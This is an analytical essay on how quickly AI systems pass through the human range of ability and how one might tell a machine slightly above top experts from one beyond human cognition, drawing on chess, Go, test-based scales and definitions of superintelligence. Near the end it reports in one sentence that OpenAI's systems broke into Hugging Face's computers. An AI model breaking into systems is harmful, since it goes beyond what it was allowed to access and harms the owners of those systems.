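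DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that on November 3, 2018, the lead researcher still called it "a bit early" to play AlphaStar. On December 12, AlphaStar won five straight games against a professional. The 21 years therefore include a long period of part-time work and about two years of work by a rich company. The game also changed during that time, since AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series, so AlphaStar hadn't necessarily reached the top of the human range.

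Chess programs took as long as they did to pass through the human range largely because they needed faster computers. Old programs worked mainly by searching through possible moves and replies. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much work, which requires about five doublings of computer speed to do in the same time. Programmers found ways to skip many bad moves, but each extra step still multiplied the work. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that this is why exponentially faster computers produced only steady progress. Human masters look at far fewer positions because they recognize which moves are worth considering.

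*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online analysis, reports that the best chess program of 1984 was rated 1631 on a 4-megahertz chip, and that by 2005 a program on a 1,200-megahertz chip had passed the best humans. That is 300 times the clock speed, or just over eight doublings. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points, so clock speed would account for 250 to 500 of the roughly 1,200 points gained. Newer chips also do more in each cycle, so hardware's share was larger than that, but better programs probably contributed a lot too.

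Grace notes that a different method might cross the range much faster. She estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points. A machine that improved with size as brains do could gain 2,000 points in about seven doublings, whereas a chess program would need 33 to 67 doublings from hardware alone. If computers doubled in power every two years, the gain would take 13 years instead of 67 to 133. But she gets the 300 points by extrapolating from the weak link between brain size and intelligence to a brain about seven standard deviations larger than normal, and she calls the correlations behind the estimate problematic.

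AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with the rules of chess and, after about four hours of playing against itself, had crossed the entire human range and overtaken the best existing program. A participant in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, refused to count this as a four-hour crossing because the first chess programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier, but conceded that the four hours might be more useful for predicting how fast future systems will improve. That seems right, because people spent those decades finding a good method, which then took only hours to work.

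The choice of cases also makes crossings look slower. Alexander was surprised by how often computers matched humans overall despite being far better in some respects and far worse in others. Another reader suggested that people only organize contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. Grace mentions arithmetic as a fast crossing, but it gets far less attention than chess because the contest was so uneven.

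### Placing people and language models on one scale

Language models don't play matches against people, so researchers compare them through tests. The difficulty is that different models have taken different tests. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations, gets around this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its common form,

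chance of success = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, that chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88 percent when it is two units above. If *a* is 3, it reaches 95 percent at one unit above.

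The Elo formula is a special case, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. The scores of two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both tests, just as the ratings of two chess players can be compared even if they have never played each other. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions.

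Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, used this approach to put models and whole tests on one scale, which they called a Rosetta Stone. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to this scale. The lab collected published human results on the same tests, sorted the people into groups and treated each group as another model.

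| Group | Score | When the best models matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet (GPT-5 scored 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Most of the average humans were people doing small paid tasks online. Skilled generalists had an advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, while domain experts had a doctorate or similar experience in the tested field. The top performers were the best individuals whose scores the lab could find.

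The gap between the domain expert and the top performer is 1.99, the same as the gap between the average human and the domain expert. If this is right, a system that has just matched the experts has covered only half the human range. That would strongly support the view that "human level" spans a wide range of ability, and it would apply directly to the company with the professor-level machine.

The top performer's score depends on only two results. A leading player scored 90 percent on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and a student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent on hard competition mathematics. Neither result is much evidence about the best physicists or biologists. When the lab later revised its data, it moved the medalist into the domain expert group.

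A small change in such results would move the top of the scale far. If *a* is 1, a score of 90 percent puts someone 2.20 units above a test's difficulty, and 95 percent puts them 2.94 units above. Models improving at the recent pace would take about 11 months to gain the extra 0.75 units. The lab's 95 percent range for its forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include any uncertainty about where the top performers belong.

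The forecast extends a straight line through the scores of the best models. They took 29 months to get from the average human to the domain expert, so crossing an equal gap would take another 29 months, until October 2027. The line has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest model on a related index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the earlier pace.

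Models haven't always improved at this pace, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and use them for training. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools. If a new training method can cut the time models take to cross the human range to a half or a third, that time is weak evidence of how wide the range is.

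One critic of the lab's scale objected that average humans and experts still have jobs, so models can't have passed them. The lab answered that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the models, but agreed that this doesn't mean a model can do an expert's work. The tests leave out unclear instructions, colleagues and projects that last for months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of British government testing, also finds that models are rapidly surpassing expert baselines.

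### Four scales instead of one

The lab had to leave out eight of the 38 tests to get its ranking of people. These were tests of common sense and simple puzzles that people find easy but models used to do badly on. With all 38 tests included, the average human ranked above the experts. This happened because average people had mostly taken the easy puzzles, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams, and the scale measured difficulty by how badly models did.

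In late August 2026 the lab published a new version with four abilities instead of one. The weight of each ability varies by test, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most.

The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of questions about hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 80.9 percent, while people with doctorates in the field scored 43.3 percent. On fluid intelligence, which the lab measured mainly with abstract visual puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average human and reached the skilled generalist, but were still below the experts. They were just reaching the skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks such as programming projects. Humans led on the fourth ability, but the lab measured it with older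 question-and-answer tests that nobody had given to the newest models, so that lead is little evidence that humans are still ahead.

If the trends continue in a straight line, models will match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On the same assumption, they will pass committees of experts on agentic capabilities by mid-2027.

These results depend on assumptions as well as data. The average test-taker had only about six scores, which filled 6 percent of the table of tests and test-takers. Many different sets of abilities fitted so few scores equally well, so the lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and biased the estimates toward placing each new model above the same company's previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average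 human on fluid intelligence. The calculation was also done just before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

Models can take almost five years to cross the human range or almost no time, depending on which abilities researchers measure together. On the single scale, they needed 29 months to get from the average human to the domain expert and will need as long again to reach the top. On the new scale for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 is above all the human groups, so there was hardly any crossing to measure. The lab thinks this reflects how much models can recall more than how well they do science. No expert can remember all of chemistry, but a model trained on much of the world's text comes close.

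### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 someone wrote on social media that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the drawing with the "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism." He also said that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on it, and that the gap still spanned less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He thought machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

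Some readers were puzzled because they had always thought the drawing was about the space above Einstein, and recent AI had no bearing on that. Yudkowsky explained that he had meant only the time machines would take to cover the gap. He did not retract his claim about how much room there is above Einstein.

How wrong he was depends on what he had predicted. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had said that AI was likely at some point to make a fast jump in ability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One commenter who had worked at MIRI remembered understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to more powerful than humanity within days, weeks or months. Another replied that the debate was about machines much more advanced than today's, so the jump might still be coming.

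Several people defended the drawing by arguing that language models are a special case. These models learn by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them to a roughly human level. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people, but there is no comparable body of text by people cleverer than Einstein, so each further improvement needs new research. On this account, progress slowed near the human level because the easy data ran out, and a machine that learned in some other way might pass through the human range without slowing.

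A commenter objected that the measurements show no such slowdown. The length of task that models can complete, for example, had grown at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it. Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated, which supports the objection. But the two sides were partly timing different things, like the people who argued about AlphaZero. A single training run takes a model from random output to fluent English in months, and progress measured that way can look like a jump followed by a crawl. The field as a whole improves from one year to the next, and its progress can look steady.

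Another defense is that knowledge can stand in for intelligence. A model that has read millions of solved problems can solve a new one by finding a similar one, even if it isn't very clever. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so the machine passes slowly through the human range. Its proposer pointed out that models need far more examples than people do to learn. Someone else added that a person who plays 1,000 games of chess improves much more than a program that plays 1,000.

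The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because programs can easily play millions of games against themselves, and researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. Game-playing networks are also much smaller than brains, and larger networks tend to need less data. The lab's later results fit the idea better, since models did best on tasks that relied most on recall and trailed the experts on unfamiliar puzzles. But it isn't obvious that knowledge and intelligence are separate. The experiment with the runner who learned to remember 79 digits suggests that a good deal of what we call intelligence in a physicist is knowing how to approach a problem.

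The simplest defense of Yudkowsky's figure is that a few years is a short time. One commenter said that even if the step from the village idiot to Einstein took ten more years and two major theoretical breakthroughs, he would still call the curve nearly vertical. It would look that way on a graph that starts in 1950. On the lab's single scale, the step from the average human to the top performer takes just under five years, or about 6 percent of the time since 1950, which agrees well with the figure.

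But counting from 1950 makes the human range look like a small part of the total, because for most of those 75 years there were no language models and no computers that could have run them. OpenAI released GPT-1, its first GPT model, in June 2018. Models then took four and a half years to reach the average human on the lab's scale and, if the forecast is right, will take slightly longer to get from there to the top of the human range. If we count from 2018, that second stretch is about half the total time.

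Some defenders also said that today's models are so unlike human minds that we can't learn anything about the drawing from them. This may be true, but it makes the prediction very hard to test, because defenders can dismiss any slow crossing as involving the wrong kind of machine and count only fast ones as evidence.

### Years of work at either end

When researchers have timed the progress of a whole field, machines have always taken years to pass through the human range, from three years for ImageNet to about 49 for chess. This is good evidence against the idea that a machine at an ordinary person's level will soon reach Einstein's because the two people's brains are so similar, though it comes only from the methods engineers have had so far.

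Chess programs went from beginner to champion mostly through faster computers and gradual improvements in search, and they kept improving at much the same pace as they passed Kasparov. They needed no special discovery to get past a rating of 2700. This fits the idea that genius differs from ordinary ability in degree better than the idea that it differs in kind. But a program that examines millions of positions a second doesn't play chess the way Kasparov did, so how it reached the top may be a poor guide to how he did.

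The company with the professor-level machine would most like to know how long it takes to get from expert to top human performer. In chess, going from 2200, a strong expert's rating, to Kasparov's 2851 would take 15 years at the machines' average pace. On the lab's single scale, going from domain expert to top performer takes 29 months. In recalling scientific facts, the best models have already reached the top performers' level. Nobody has a figure for discovery in physics, because no test of discovery has scores that range from a student's to Einstein's.

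## How to tell a system slightly above the experts from one beyond human cognition

Suppose the company improves its professor-level machine for a year and then finds that it outperforms every living physicist on every task. The machine might be slightly better than the best of them, or it might be doing physics that none of them could ever follow. Some well-known definitions of superintelligence don't distinguish these cases, because they specify whom a machine has to beat but not by how much.

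### Definitions that stop at the best human

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a person. A Competent machine reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman machine outperforms everyone, and the paper calls one that does so across a wide range of tasks artificial superintelligence (ASI).

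In a field with a million trained people, 10,000 are above the 99th percentile, so an Exceptional machine could still be well behind the top performers. A Superhuman machine has passed them all. Superhuman is the highest grade, so a chess program that beat the champion by 51 points to 49 would get the same grade as one that won every game. Morris and colleagues add that a Superhuman system might do things no human can do, such as communicate with animals, but they have no separate grade for that.

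*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does include a margin, but a statistical one. For each family of tasks, it compares the machine with a group of experts:

*m* = (machine's average score − experts' average score) / standard error

The machine counts as superhuman on those tasks if *m*, its average lead divided by the standard error, reaches a threshold such as 2. Superintelligence also requires continuing self-improvement. The standard error is how much the average lead would typically vary by chance, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. Suppose the machine leads by half a point on average, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 and *m* is 0.5. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 0.25 and *m* is 2. The longer test makes it more certain that the lead exists, but the lead is still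 half a point.

### The human range as a ruler

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, uses the human range to measure ability above it. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is as skilled as the best human researcher, but works 30 times as fast and runs in many copies. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is also more skilled than the best human, by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at an AI company.

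They explain "twice the gap" in two ways that don't agree. Suppose the best researcher is *R* times as good as the median. If the gap doubles "in log space," the machine has to be *R*² times as good as the best researcher. But they also describe the machine as "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median, which makes it 4*R* times as good as the best. The two definitions match only when *R* is 4. If *R* is 1.5, the machine has to be 2.25 times as good under the first and 6 times under the second. If *R* is 8, the figures are 64 and 32.

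Chess ratings are already logarithmic, so the first version is easy to apply to them. If the median grandmaster is rated 2500 and the champion 2850, a program needs 3550 to count as superintelligent, which is the champion's rating plus twice the 350-point gap. The best program of July 2020, rated 3558, would just qualify. If the comparison group also includes weaker masters, so that the median falls to 2300, the requirement rises to 3950 and the same program falls short.

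This definition also makes the space above the human range depend on the width of that range, although the two are different quantities. Someone who thinks the professor and Einstein are almost equally intelligent would have to call a machine superintelligent even if it was barely better than Einstein.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure how hard the extra step would be. They estimate that human researchers working without AI help would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, with an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years. Superintelligence in every field would take them another 95 years, with a range of 2.4 to a million years.

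Other writers have named the stage before that. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the forecast, defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as one at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a period when machines modestly exceed people at almost all economically useful work.

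In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Extra speed alone doesn't count. Chalmers acknowledges that this assumes we can compare the intelligence of different systems. In a review on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that telling AI+ from AI++ would require measuring intelligence. Comparing with a mouse makes this harder, because a test that a mouse can take, such as finding food in a maze, would hardly separate Einstein from a child.

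### Beating everyone at once

Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with whole fields of research. To count as ASI under their definition, a system has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it about ten times faster. The experts can use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could match any machine by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

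A group of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work, but the company's 10,000 fast copies of a professor would do more than that in a year. If the copies coordinated well and made different mistakes from one another, they might meet even this very high standard and still be bounded by human cognition.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can. This definition comes closer to describing a system beyond human cognition, but people may be unable to perform a feat simply because they are too slow.

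The definitions differ most on a machine that is only slightly better than the best humans. An example would be a machine that beats the best human at every task by 55 points to 45, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points in chess, and runs as a single copy at human speed.

| Definition | Verdict on this machine |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Superintelligent |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Superhuman on any test that is long enough |
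| AI Futures Project | As good as the top experts, but not superintelligent |
| Chalmers | AI+, but not AI++ |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not superintelligent |

### The best specialist in every field

A machine can surpass every individual without beating anyone at their own specialty. If it equaled the best specialist in each field, it would have a range of abilities that no person has ever had, since nobody is both the best physicist and the best surgeon. Genewein and colleagues say that even ordinary expert performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI.

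Breadth of knowledge can produce discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. No paper connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea.

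A machine that had read both sets of papers could have made the connection without being a better doctor than anyone who wrote them. Two specialists could also have made it by talking to each other. But 20 fields form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most of those conversations never happen. The machine would therefore find things that humanity had missed, but specialists would understand them at once.

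### Winning by a wide margin

The simplest way to tell whether a machine is slightly or far above the best humans is to see how easily it beats them. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating ever, 2882, in 2014. Under the Elo formula, he would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against a 2020 program rated 3558.

However, the program's rating comes from games against other programs, and Carlsen's comes from games against people. A rating predicts results only within the group of players used to calculate it, and programs rarely play people. Carlsen should score six points in a hundred games if the programs' ratings are 200 points too high, and less than one if they are 200 points too low.

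Handicap games avoid this problem because the handicap needed to make a match even directly measures the program's lead. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo still won 2.5 to 1.5. Second Thoughts claims that no program could beat the champion after giving up its queen.

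A program that beats champions may still lose to weaker players. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any professional. Researchers had used another program to search for its weaknesses, and Pelrine learned to exploit one of them with an attack that a beginner could have defended against.

Even an enormous margin doesn't put a machine beyond human cognition, because, like a calculator, it might only be faster.

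### Finding what nobody had found

When a machine discovers something new, a human might still have been able to discover it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that found faster ways of sorting short lists. One of its improvements removed a single instruction from a routine that programmers had used for years, and any of them could check that the shorter version worked.

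Sometimes an apparent discovery has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them.

Many real discoveries may need only patience. Physics World quotes the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora as saying that AI is better than humans at mathematics because it is "basically tireless." Suppose there are 1,000 neglected problems, and a competent mathematician has a 2 percent chance of solving any one of them in a month. Hardly anyone will spend the month. A machine no better than that mathematician could spend the equivalent of 100 months on each. If its attempts were independent, it would solve about 870 of the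 problems, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 87 percent.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 6, 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. A mathematician who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need almost 28 years to check them all by hand. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, but that takes far less work than checking the proof. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

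The number of manuscripts is therefore weak evidence of how far the model is above human mathematicians. A more informative number would be how many of the problems good mathematicians had worked on for years without solving. Solving those would be strong evidence that a machine is better than the best humans. It still would not show that the machine is beyond human cognition, because mathematicians might easily understand the solutions once they saw them.

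### Learning from the machine

Anything people can come to understand is within the bounds of human cognition, so one way to test those bounds is to have a machine teach people. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. They looked inside its network for patterns that influenced its moves but were rare in human games. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

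The experiment shows that top players can learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered. But it tested only four players, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers had also discarded any pattern they couldn't teach to another chess network. This may have removed the ideas humans would find hardest, so the experiment can't show whether AlphaZero had ideas that no one could learn.

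Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five games to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then helped DeepMind test it. Over about five months, his world ranking rose from 633rd to the 300s. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

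Some of this improvement may be memorization. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves from around the time a strong Go program became publicly available, and found the largest gains early in the game, where players can copy a program's openings. Later positions are nearly always new, so players need to understand them. Professionals also remain far behind the best programs. They have learned some of what the programs can do, but nobody knows whether the rest takes more time, more calculation or ideas that people can't grasp.

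### Moves that nobody can explain

Chess endgame tablebases contain moves that are certainly correct but that no player can explain. They list the best result from every position with a few pieces left. A program builds them by starting with every checkmate position and working backward, marking the positions from which a player can force one of these, until it finds no more. The tablebase for up to seven pieces covers more than 400 trillion positions, and the longest win in it takes 549 moves.

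Players who go through one of these long wins see hundreds of moves with no visible plan. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier example that a grandmaster would be no better at it than someone who had learned the game the day before. If a machine were beyond human cognition whenever people couldn't explain its results, the tablebase program would be far beyond it.

Yet the program follows a procedure that uses no ideas about chess. A patient student can understand it in ten minutes and see why it must give the right answer. A 549-move win may have no explanation simpler than the list of positions. In that case, no mind could understand it better than we do.

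Other tablebase wins are easier to learn. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, the US champion, bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves while a tablebase defended perfectly. Perfect play wins in at most 31 moves, but Browne failed. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the 50th move. Judging by his first attempt alone would have overstated how far the tablebase was beyond him.

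Noahpinion, an economics blog, suggests that science may contain many patterns that fall between these two cases. It calls them "cloud laws," patterns too complicated for one person to grasp or pass on, but regular enough for AI to use. Its main example is language, which AI models can produce fluently although no linguist has reduced it to a set of simple laws. Other examples might include economies, plasmas and turbulent air.

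If cloud laws exist, a machine could control a plasma correctly for years without any physicist understanding how. But ordinary people working together can also produce something that none of them understands. The same blog describes such a case at the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for making computer chips are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimeter. Nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how it makes them, because each employee knows a different set of small tricks.

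A short method that people can't understand would be better evidence of an idea beyond human reach. Suppose a small program played those long endings perfectly without looking anything up, and other machines could learn its method from a few hundred examples. The program would have to contain some general idea, because it would be far too small to store trillions of positions. If the best players studied it for twenty years and still couldn't learn that idea, their failure would more likely be due to the limits of their minds than to the game itself.

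### When the examiners are the limit

People who write a test usually need to know the answers, so they can't write many questions far above their own ability. Mistakes in their answer key also matter more as the machine gets better. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the official answers to four are wrong. A machine that answers everything correctly scores 96, while an expert who shares the examiners' four mistakes and gets one other question wrong scores 99.

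*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test of 60 research projects in 11 fields, which took more than 31,000 hours of human work to build. An AI system tries each project with full instructions, then with only the name or type of method, and then with only the goal and the data. Across 18 combinations of models and software, the average score fell from 50.91 with full instructions to 29.10 with only the method, and to 26.62 when the system had to choose its own. Having to choose a method therefore lowered scores only slightly, and the systems struggled mainly to turn a method into a working procedure.

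The best system, a version of GPT-5.6, scored 51.60 when it had to choose its own method. This is useful evidence about whether AI can do research independently. But the projects came from existing scientific sources, and experts prepared a reference solution for each, so even a perfect score would show only that a system could reach results people had already reached. A system that found something better than the reference solution might lose points for it.

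Examiners can avoid this limit when it is easier to check an answer than to find one. Noahpinion reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for 87 years. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). A calculation called the Jacobian determinant shows how much the rule stretches or shrinks a small area around each point. Here it is

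1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1

at every point. This rule can also be reversed, by subtracting *y*² again. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another rule of the same kind reverses the first. To refute it, someone needs only one rule that has a constant determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Finding one could take a century, but a good student can check it with calculus and arithmetic.

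People can check an answer without understanding it. According to Noahpinion, even Terence Tao used AI to help him understand a solution. Similarly, anyone can see who won a game, even if they can't follow the winner's moves. People can therefore use proofs and games to recognize a machine far better than they are.

Strategy and forecasting don't have this advantage. Suppose an expert predicts the winner in 70 percent of elections and a machine in 73 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. It would take about 1,800 elections for the machine's lead to reach twice the standard error. A government that follows a machine's advice about a war can't go back and try a general's plan instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think machines will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events, because too much depends on chance. If they are right,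 a far better mind would do hardly any better on these tasks, so a forecasting test would not reveal its greater ability.

### How long people took to recognize Einstein's theory

Scientific theories are in between, because experiments can check them, but sometimes only after decades. Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in November 1915. It explained why Mercury's orbit shifts by an extra 43 seconds of arc per century, which had puzzled astronomers since 1859. Second Thoughts is therefore not quite right that no observation at the time required the theory, though it may be right that physicists would have taken much longer to find it without Einstein.

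The theory also predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Three telescopes gave results of 1.98, 1.61 and 0.93 arcseconds, the last close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers rejected the third result because the images were poor, and newspapers announced that Einstein had overthrown Newton.

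The Nobel committee was less impressed. Allvar Gullstrand, a member who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the optics of the eye, wrote a report against relativity. Einstein received the 1921 prize a year late, mainly for his work on light.

Physicists took longer still to see what the theory implied. Within weeks of its completion, Karl Schwarzschild found a solution to its equations that describes what we now call a black hole. Einstein argued in 1939 that such objects could not exist, and most physicists did not take them seriously until the 1960s.

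If a theorist can misjudge their own theory after 24 years, then experts being confused by a machine's theory for a decade would not show that the theory was beyond human cognition. Experts could also overlook the theory, because most theories that overturn accepted physics are wrong and nobody has time to study them all. If a machine proposed 1,000 theories, only one of which was right, and each took an expert a year to assess, finding the right one could take up to 1,000 years of expert work.

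### What would justify each verdict

The company could measure its machine's lead over physicists with handicaps, as chess players do. It would give both sides the same fifty new problems, with answers that are easy to check. The machine would get a month, while different groups of physicists, working alone or in teams, would get a month, a year or ten years.

If the best physicists can solve as many problems in a month as the machine does, the machine is at their level. If they need a year, or a team of ten, to match it, it is somewhat above them. If no group can match it, even in ten years, it is far above them. Even then, it would be bounded by human cognition if physicists could read its solutions and use the same ideas on their own problems.

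Showing that the machine was beyond human cognition would take much more evidence. The machine would have to keep giving correct answers that no search through possibilities could have found in the time it had. Physicists would have to fail to learn its methods after years of study with the machine as their teacher. Other machines would have to learn the methods from the same lessons, because otherwise the physicists might have failed only because the lessons were bad.

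Even the conclusion that a machine is beyond human cognition could change, because a later generation might invent a concept that makes its solutions understandable. The conclusion that a machine is bounded is no more secure, because a machine whose first fifty solutions are all understandable might produce a fifty-first that isn't.

### Whether superintelligence is already here

People disagreed in 2026 about whether machines had already passed these levels. In July, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the OpenAI chief believed runaway AI progress had begun. OpenAI's systems had recently broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but an expert said this didn't prove Altman right. In August, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) noted that people still chose the goals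 of AI research and checked its results.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the Nvidia head had given "no evidence and no definitions," according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester replied that some of Marcus's own requirements for AGI look more like superintelligence. OpenAI's president pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The organization behind the test says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that any single test could establish it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. People can solve all of these games, so solving them could not show that a machine is beyond human cognition.

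Noahpinion says AGI or ASI is "certainly here" and quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says superintelligence arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental." Sosin suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then to your ten smartest friends. Fable 5 would probably seem smarter, because it can talk knowledgeably about almost anything. But few people have a friend who is the best in the world at something, and an hour's conversation wouldn't show whether a machine could do such a person's work. Passing Sosin's test would be good evidence of breadth, but not of ability above the top performers.

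In posts that Noahpinion quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that superintelligence might remain incremental because making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements are small. He thinks the smartest people are close to that limit, though not quite at it. Machines would still have more speed and memory, but people can get much of that from computers. If Chollet is right, no machine will ever surpass us by as much as we surpass a mouse. Noahpinion replies that people couldn't use cloud laws even with computers and colleagues, because they would have to simplify the patterns to explain them to one another. Neither side has a measurement of how close humans are to the limit.

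Others expect superintelligence soon but don't claim it is here. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought it might arrive the following year. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people who work on AI safety expect machines to automate most AI research within a few years and then quickly become far more capable than any human.

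Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, who wrote that superintelligence "is arriving." He was reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. Nobody had verified the proof at the time. Many of the best mathematicians have tried to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. A correct proof would be much better evidence of ability above the top performers than hundreds of solutions to neglected problems, though it would be hard to tell how much Claude had contributed.
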